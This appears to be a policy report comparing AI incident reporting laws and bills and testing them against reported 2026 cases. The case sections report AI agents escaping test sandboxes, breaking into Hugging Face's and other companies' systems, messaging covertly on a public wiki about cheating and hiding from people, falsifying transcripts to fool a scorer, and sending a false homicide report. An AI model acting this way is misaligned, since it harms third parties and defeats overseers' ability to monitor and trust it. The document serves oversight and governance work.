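The bill came from a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections, a serious omission for incident reporting because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has failed to report something.

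### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead require reports of what a model does or can do. The bill was introduced on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The bill would require developers to report attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access, as well as theft of model weights and some attempted thefts. Developers would also have to report discovering that a model could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, or could automate AI research with serious implications for security. Because such a discovery is reportable in itself, the bill combines incident reporting with the sharing of evaluation results.

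The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers and models to cover, based on their capabilities or other thresholds. Covered developers would have to report within seven days, or sooner if there was an imminent risk of serious harm, and send further reports as they learned more. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day a violation continued.

The Secretary could also demand records and testimony to check whether developers were complying. Reports would be exempt from public records laws, and nobody could use one as evidence against the developer that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer could still be liable for the incident based on evidence from other sources.

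Neither bill seems close to becoming law. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### How definitions decide which events count

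What developers must report depends heavily on each law's definitions, as four hypothetical events show. The EU column uses the Commission's interpretation of Article 55 and assumes that the Act covers the model. The other columns assume that the developer and its model meet the relevant thresholds.

| Event | EU Article 55 | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
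| A spy copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers, causing no injury | Probably reportable | Usually not | Probably | Probably |
| A model tries to disable its monitoring during ordinary work, but fails | Probably not | Only if it used deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably only on the same condition | Yes |
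| A chatbot's advice leads to one user's death | Yes | No | No | Not because of the death alone |

No regime clearly covers all four. The EU's definition covers harm to individuals best, while the AI Incident Reporting Act covers warning signs best. The Act's list of reportable activity is long but doesn't include deaths, so a developer would have to report a fatal incident only if it also revealed a listed behavior or capability.

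**Actual harm or risk of harm.** A definition based on harm is relatively easy to apply, because people can usually agree on whether someone died. But developers then report only after the harm that a report might have helped prevent. The definition can also miss harm spread over many events. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found neither California nor the EU has a way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. If AI agents exploited one flaw to steal $100 million from each of 12 banks, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but California's $1 billion threshold might not apply because it refers to a single incident.

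The definition of property also affects whether digital harm counts. The FRONTIER Act expressly includes intangible property, so destroying valuable data would count towards its $1 billion threshold. Under the EU definition, destroying data might not count as harm to property.

The two US bills and the state laws can apply to models that a company uses only internally. It is less certain whether EU rules cover these models, although an incident may become reportable if a released model was also involved. California's law and the FRONTIER Act exclude deception during a test only if the test was designed to elicit it. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a similar exclusion, but it doesn't apply if the model would probably behave the same way after release.

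**Near misses.** The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report an event that was reasonably likely to cause serious harm and failed to do so only because of luck or someone else's actions. For example, if an AI agent obtained the password to a water plant's control system and caused no harm only because the plant was offline, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own safeguards had stopped the agent, the near-miss clause would not apply, though the attempt might still be reportable.

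This is a reasonable way to limit the number of reports, because luck can't be relied on to prevent harm again. But regulators would learn less about safeguards that barely worked. LawAI recommends a broader duty to report near misses and anything else the developer considers important for public safety or national security. The Frontier Model Forum would rather have developers report near misses voluntarily.

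The developer is the first to decide whether an event meets the reporting threshold under each of these regimes, since nobody else knows about it. The wording of the threshold determines how much discretion the developer has. An engineer can check a log to see whether a model's weights left the company's servers, but whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. LawAI therefore prefers categories based on observable events, and would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

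Requiring developers to report observable events can produce too many reports, however. AI agents may often circumvent minor controls, for example by using a password they found in a file to finish a coding task. If developers had to report every case, the serious ones could be hard to find. Lawmakers could instead require immediate reports only when an agent reaches systems outside the company or defeats a control meant to prevent severe harm, and periodic totals for all other cases.

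Legislators can also leave the details to a regulator, but this takes time. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", and the AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary choose which developers it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, the definition of what companies had to report was still unsettled.

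### Common report formats

A developer with customers in Europe and the US may soon have to report the same incident to several governments. A common format would save the developer some work. More importantly, it would let regulators combine reports and look for patterns.

The required contents of reports vary a great deal. The FRONTIER Act starts from a list much like California's short form and lets the Under Secretary add to it. Neither law requires the developer to explain the cause of an incident or to submit follow-up reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires both. The developer must report what it knows about the cause, including any attacker, vulnerability or failed safeguard. Follow-up reports matter because the cause of an AI failure may take weeks to establish.

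The EU has separate templates for its two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models under Article 55. The Commission published a draft of the high-risk template in September 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the EU wants to align its approach with international work such as the OECD's incident monitor.

The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework as a global benchmark. Dixon and Frase, whose work Sidhu and colleagues review, build on the OECD's definition and suggest five standard components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the surrounding circumstances. Unlike the OECD, they include near misses. This matters because a form designed around harm is poorly suited to recording events that harmed nobody. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing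 templates collect inconsistent information, so they propose their own.

OpenAI has also called for common global standards, and LawAI suggests that the EU's rules could be a starting point. But it is easier to agree on a common form than on a common definition of a reportable incident. Even if California and the EU adopted identical forms, a developer would still have to report a chatbot-related death in only one of them. Governments could get most of the benefit of common standards by sharing a core set of fields, such as the model, date, cause, effects and response, while keeping their own rules on when to file.

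### The reporting duties compared

| Law or bill | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or other serious harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches as the Commission reads it | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
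| EU Article 73 (partly deferred) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or other serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Set by member states |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Cal OES, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
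| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours | New York State | $1 million for a first violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm and some deception by models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Commerce Department, or law enforcement in urgent cases | $1 million per violation per day |
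| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Dangerous behavior or capabilities, stolen weights and some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent | Commerce Department | $2 million per violation per day |

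## Which AI incidents of 2026 had to be reported

In 2026, AI models that companies were training or testing broke into other companies' systems, took over a public website and sent false information to government agencies. California's law did not clearly require a report in any of the cases below, and the EU's reporting duty clearly applied to only one. The public mostly learned of them because a developer chose to disclose them, or because victims, journalists or volunteer researchers did so first.

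### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release, although its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

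| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders responsible don't know about the message board |
| July 11 | Agents start breaking into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about the breach |
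| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its models to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had itself detected the intrusion into its systems, knew that AI agents were behind it and had told law enforcement, but did not know which model the agents were using. Without OpenAI's disclosure five days later, the public might never have found out whose they were.

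OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack ten days after it began, but only one day after tracing it to its own models. Most of the delay was therefore in detection, and a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does little to shorten that. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running on these tests.

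In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to steal the answers to their test. A week later, it added that the models had accessed accounts on four other services during the incident and a few accounts during other evaluations.

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Outsiders could not have worked out this new explanation for the attack from OpenAI's first statement.

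The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and most of the later attack on its own systems. The investigation also didn't cover the company's response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The public therefore has a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely on OpenAI to learn what its managers knew.

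### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, California's emergency services office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

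The breach did not have to be reported under the act, mainly because nobody died or was injured and the damage fell far short of what the act defines as a catastrophe. Agents could have copied far more of Hugging Face's data without triggering a report.

The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This may overstate the exclusion, because the act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR found that, to fool the automated scorer, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This was arguably deception of the developer under the act. But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased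 catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. These might have helped more than a reporting duty, because auditors could have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of its riskiest tests.

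California still has other ways to get information. Its attorney general announced an investigation into the hack, but an investigation can only start once someone makes the incident public.

### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for initial reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days began when OpenAI linked its models to the breach on July 20, the initial report was due by July 25.

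OpenAI had a legal duty to report in July, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect only in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The notification is evidence that companies sometimes comply with such duties, but not that fines made OpenAI comply.

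A similar incident could fall outside the EU duty if it involved only an internal model never placed on the EU market. In this case, the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol made it harder to argue that the Act didn't apply. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a developer whose research model escapes on its own has a plausible reason not to report it.

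Whether an incident had to be reported could also depend on the type of harm. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, can more easily argue than OpenAI that stealing files is not a serious incident.

Even when developers report incidents as required, the information mostly goes to the regulator. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The public and other developers learned about the Hugging Face breach from accounts that no law required.

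### The German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI agents started posting there on May 24, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison. A moderator noticed on June 2 and began cleaning up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July.

The agents used the site to exchange messages while working on tasks OpenAI had given them. Some messages were about cheating on those tasks or hiding the agents' behavior from people. Two of the researchers who found the posts in late August, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had been searching the internet for unauthorized activity by AI agents. Reuters reported the findings on September 4, 103 days after the first posts on the site, in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website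 in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers also saw signs that people connected to OpenAI had visited the site shortly before the activity stopped. If so, the company may have known about the posts by June 22, 74 days before the public did. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning the models had not followed human intentions, and said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such cases.

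After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki. This is a point in favor of mandatory reporting, since OpenAI disclosed the incident to a regulator that had a reporting law after apparently refusing to tell legislators who had only asked.

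It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. OpenAI could have sent it promptly in the summer or only after reporters started asking questions. Nor has anyone explained which duty it was meant to fulfil. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither of the code's most relevant categories, security breaches and serious harm. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they did measurable damage beyond the trouble they caused the site's moderator. OpenAI may have reported the incident as a precaution. If so, an unclear duty can still prompt reports that the law does not strictly require.

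SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident either. Of the two bills in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act probably would have covered it, because it lists a model's attempts to evade oversight.

Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. By September 10, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consisted of a few posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents, so they didn't know whom to ask for an explanation.

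### Incidents that companies and testers disclosed

Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents sent the incomplete applications after the exercise's practice websites failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the government had not processed any of them when the mistake was discovered. In another test, a model sent authorities in Philadelphia a false report of a homicide.

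Anthropic reported these incidents, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) made them public on October 9, about five months after the first visa application. The White House responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such behavior immediately.

None of the AI reporting laws seems to have required Anthropic to report these incidents. The visa forms were open to the public, so filling them in was not a security breach, and nobody was hurt. A false homicide report could have been more serious if the police had acted on it, but California's law doesn't require reports of near misses, and the EU's definition excludes them too.

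Google announced on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about the incident, that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes legal experts' doubts about how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. The incident resembles the Hugging Face breach, so Google probably had to report it in the EU if the Act covered the model.

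In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted that their models had escaped restrictions, according to KQED, which warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean that nothing had happened. Meta disclosed an incident within days of the Hugging Face breach, and Google followed in September. This sequence looks a little like the unravelling that economists predict, in which each disclosure puts pressure on companies that haven't disclosed. But Google's disclosure also followed a reporter's questions, so reputational pressure alone may not have been enough to prompt it.

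On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for investigating and publishing such cases, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also mentions a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. That process could matter more than the publications, since the company's leaders had not learned the significance of what one of their teams saw in May.

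Organizations that test other companies' models can have incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said these actions were separate from the Hugging Face breach. Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI have also voluntarily published accounts of incidents. The main reporting laws put the duty on the companies that develop or provide models, so an outside tester may know about a failure without having to report it.

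### What the cases have in common

An incident can be legally reportable, disclosed by the developer and found by outsiders all at once, as the Hugging Face breach was.

| Incident | Legally reportable? | Reported voluntarily to the public? | Found by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Yes in the EU, no in California | Yes, by OpenAI after Hugging Face's own disclosure | Yes, by the victim |
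| OpenAI agents take over the German wiki | Unclear in the EU, no in California | Only after Reuters reported it | Yes, by volunteer researchers |
| Agent activity on other websites | Unclear | Mostly not, and the developer is often unknown | Yes, by volunteer researchers |
| Gemini model accesses three companies' systems | Probably in the EU, probably not in California | Yes, after a newspaper's inquiry | Partly |
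| Anthropic agents send visa applications and a false homicide report | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Unsanctioned actions in UK AI Security Institute tests | Probably no duty on the tester | Yes, by the Institute | Yes, if a government tester counts as an outsider |
| Accounts by Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Probably no duty on either | Yes | No |

Outsiders were best able to discover incidents in which agents left traces on the public internet or attacked a company with good security. They had little chance of finding the visa applications and could not see the message board inside OpenAI's network. Mandatory reporting would therefore be most useful for the incidents marked "no" in the table's last column.

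The table includes only incidents that somebody has made public, so it can't show how many others developers missed or kept to themselves. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so the table is clearly incomplete.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and they estimate how many they missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose developers privately recorded 20 incidents and outsiders found 10, with 5 on both lists. Outsiders would have found a quarter of the incidents that developers recorded (5 ÷ 20). If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there would be 40 in total (10 ÷ ¼). The two lists together contain 25 incidents, so neither group would have found the other 15.

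A regulator could make such an estimate only if developers let it see their private records. The estimate would probably still be too low, because the method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, and outsiders can't find failures that stay within a company's network. But even a low estimate would be more informative than the current list. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically, which would provide one of the two lists.

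### GovAI's proposals

GovAI published its brief on September 18. It makes seven recommendations, of which three would directly increase the share of incidents that someone reports or can trace:

- **Near misses.** Developers would have to report them, not just incidents that caused harm.
- **Training, evaluation and internal use.** The duty would cover incidents caused by models at any of these stages. This would remove the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models.
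- **Attribution.** Agents would be easier to trace to the company running them.

The near-miss proposal might have made a difference in May, when OpenAI's team saw forbidden internet access more than six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. If the company had been required to report near misses, someone would have had to decide whether this event qualified, and the people who later restarted the tests might have learned about the message board. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

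A duty to report near misses might have changed nothing. The regulator would have received a short description of an agent leaving notes and reaching the internet, and OpenAI's staff, who knew far more about the system, did not see the danger at the time. The main benefit of such a duty may be that it forces companies to pass warnings up to people who can act on them.

Better attribution would be especially useful to outsiders. If agents had carried a reliable identifier, the volunteers who found activity on 14 websites could have reported it to the responsible company or a regulator. A badly behaved agent might hide or fake its identifier, so the developer would need to attach it in a way the agent couldn't change.

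GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The METR investigation is the best argument for them, since it explained the attack better than OpenAI's first statement did, but it also shows the weakness of letting the company set the conditions. Unlike an investigator with legal powers, METR needed an invitation. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

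Investigations depend on records, so GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that the state laws require reports but don't say what evidence a company must keep or what investigation should follow. The Hugging Face case suggests that a preservation rule would also need to protect records from tampering. METR's data left out a small part of the agents' activity, and the agents had tampered with some of the transcripts. Neither problem seems to have changed the conclusions, but more capable agents could damage the evidence more.

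The remaining recommendations are to trial safe harbours for early reporting and to require developers to plan how to fix failures. Someone would check that they do so and share the lessons across the industry.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout model development.

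The monitoring requirement is the best part of the proposal because it would make developers less tempted to avoid looking for incidents they would have to report. OpenAI said on August 26 that it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models during all training and evaluation in which they use tools, so the law would make its competitors do something it already does.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is much narrower. It covers behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means that some near misses would count. But when applied to this year's cases, the definition would leave out many of them:

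- The Hugging Face breach would be reportable, and so probably would the Gemini incident.
- The wiki takeover probably would not be, because anyone could edit the site and the agents took nothing confidential.
- The visa applications and the false homicide report would not be.
- Agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems would not be, unless they also threatened someone else's data.

The definition therefore mainly covers the kind of incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. The company may also have known about the wiki by then, since Reuters' sources said on September 4 that officials had learned of it weeks before. Even so, the proposal would improve on SB 53, which covered none of these events. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported stricter rules, welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

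### Whether broad duties would produce too many reports

The usual objection to GovAI's approach is that regulators would receive so many minor reports that they would overlook serious ones. AI models often take shortcuts, and OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees in training is simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. If every case had to be reported, a single training run could produce more reports than an emergency services office could read.

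A rule that groups events with a common cause would eliminate most reports, because regulators don't need to count individual actions. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by its attackers, and METR's investigators counted 70,000 messages and files, but these were all part of one incident that needed one report. The thousands of edits to the German wiki also formed one incident that needed one report.

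OpenAI published six cases from six months, which gives a rough idea of how many might remain. At that rate, ten developers would send a regulator 120 cases a year, or two to three a week. A legal duty would probably produce more, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish. A small specialist team could probably handle even ten times as many, about 23 a week.

AI can help sort the reports. Hugging Face used it to analyze its attackers' actions in hours instead of days. METR's investigators had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts, but warned that it was often unreliable. People would therefore still have to check anything that looked serious.

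The choice of trigger matters more than the number of reports. A duty to report whenever a model acts on an outside system without permission would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the wiki, the Gemini incident and both of Anthropic's cases. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network. A second trigger, for attempts to defeat important safeguards, could cover that, but the objection is strongest against this trigger because developers and regulators would have to agree on which safeguards are important.

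Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed on November 30 that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. The EU has begun to ask for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission could ask because it knew of the incidents.

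## Whether compulsion makes incident reports less candid

Critics of mandatory reporting argue that a duty backed by punishment leads to fewer, later and more guarded reports. They worry most about near misses.

A candid incident report could help other developers prevent a similar failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to build a case against the company that wrote it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time.

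Voluntary reports carry the same risk of punishment, so the objection is as much to punishment as to compulsion. Aviation, medicine, road transport and cybersecurity have all tried both mandatory and voluntary reporting, with very different protections for those who report.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, the authorities find out with probability *p*, and it then pays *L* plus a penalty *F* for not reporting. A developer that cares only about money will report if

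*L* < *p*(*L* + *F*)

Take an incident that would cost $5 million, a 10% chance of discovery and California's maximum fine of $1 million. Reporting costs $5 million, while silence costs an average of $0.6 million (10% of $6 million), so the developer says nothing. Three changes could reverse this:

- a penalty for silence above $45 million
- a chance of discovery above 83%
- legal protection that cuts the cost of reporting by more than 88%

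The FRONTIER Act's proposed daily fines would pass $45 million after about a month and a half.

Harsher punishment for the incident itself raises the penalty needed to deter silence. If the incident would cost $10 million instead of $5 million, the penalty for silence has to exceed $90 million. Hiding near misses is even harder to deter. A near miss that would cost only $1 million to report, but has a 1% chance of discovery, needs a penalty above $99 million.

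Real companies also worry that employees might disclose an incident, and some will report because they think it is right. The bigger limitation is that the formula treats reporting as all or nothing. A company can avoid a fine for late reporting by filing on time, even if its report leaves out the damaging parts.

### Aviation: protected reports, with and without a duty

In the US, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates causes but doesn't license pilots or regulate airlines.

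Pilots and other aviation workers can report less serious events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created in response to a crash that a near-miss report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive and analyze the reports, expecting pilots to be more open with an agency that couldn't punish them.

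NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA can't use the report to take action against the pilot. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it still records the violation, but normally waives the fine or license suspension if the pilot:

- reported within 10 days
- broke the rule inadvertently
- wasn't involved in an accident or a crime
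- had committed no violation in the previous five years

The system has received more than two million reports since 1976. Wei and Heim add that the FAA itself runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians.

These numbers show that people will admit mistakes if they feel safe doing so, but not that voluntary reporting works better than mandatory reporting, because the NASA system never replaced the duty to report accidents. No one knows what share of near misses the two million reports represent, either.

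The European Union makes many aviation near-miss reports compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report listed events that could pose a significant safety risk, generally within 72 hours. They can report other events voluntarily. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Governments generally must not prosecute unintentional violations they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this.

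Denmark had tried a similar approach earlier, in a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report near misses and made failing to do so punishable. The law also kept the reports confidential and gave controllers immunity if they reported within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports the following year, up from 15 the year before.

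A 65-fold increase in reports is hard to reconcile with the idea that compulsion itself makes people hide their mistakes. However, Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. They also don't measure how frank the reports were. The safest conclusion is that a duty to report near misses can work if the people who report are strongly protected.

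The comparison with AI is imperfect because these aviation rules mostly protect individuals, while an AI reporting law would mostly apply to companies, which have lawyers to draft their reports and shareholders who may lose money because of them.

### Medicine: voluntary reports miss most of the harm

American medical device makers have had to report near misses for decades. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries involving devices, while doctors and nurses may report voluntarily.

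Voluntary reporting has a poor record in medicine. The US General Accounting Office's *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report. Drug side effects also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that reporting systems missed a median of 94% of adverse reactions.

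Incidents go unreported partly because staff fear punishment, but also because staff don't recognise them as reportable. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed patients' records for harm and found that hospitals' own reporting systems contained only 14% of the events (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report. Immunity wouldn't have helped with those cases, but a clear list of reportable events might have.

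In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) conclude that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports led to missing incidents and data that researchers couldn't compare. The evidence supports them on the missing incidents but doesn't show that compulsion fixes the problem, because there is no equally good estimate of what device makers, who are required to report, leave out.

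The inspector general's method would also work for AI. An auditor could read a random sample of AI agents' transcripts, identify the reportable events, and see how many the developer had logged. This would measure how complete a developer's reports were without relying on its candor.

### Road vehicles: a duty with little protection

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For driver assistance, the crash must also have had a serious result, such as a death or a trip to hospital. These criteria are observable facts, so companies don't have to judge whether the software was at fault. NHTSA gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, then extended the deadline to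 five days in 2025.

Dixon and Frase cite a count of more than 736 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot between 2019 and 2023, with a significant increase over the period. Part of that increase must come from the reporting order, because companies didn't have to report these crashes before mid-2021. As with counts of AI incidents, more reports don't necessarily mean more crashes.

Cruise, a driverless car company, also filed a clearly guarded report under the order. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it separately admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

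Critics of mandatory reporting would predict an incomplete report like Cruise's, but without the order Cruise might not have told NHTSA anything. Cruise was caught because there was an injured person, a police response and video of the crash. An incomplete report about a failure inside an AI company's network would be much harder to expose.

### Cybersecurity: protection before compulsion

Sharing is voluntary under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing information about threats, such as the addresses attackers use. It also exempts this information from public records laws and limits regulators' use of it against the companies. Companies can therefore share what they know about an attacker quite safely, but the Act gives them little reason to explain their own mistakes.

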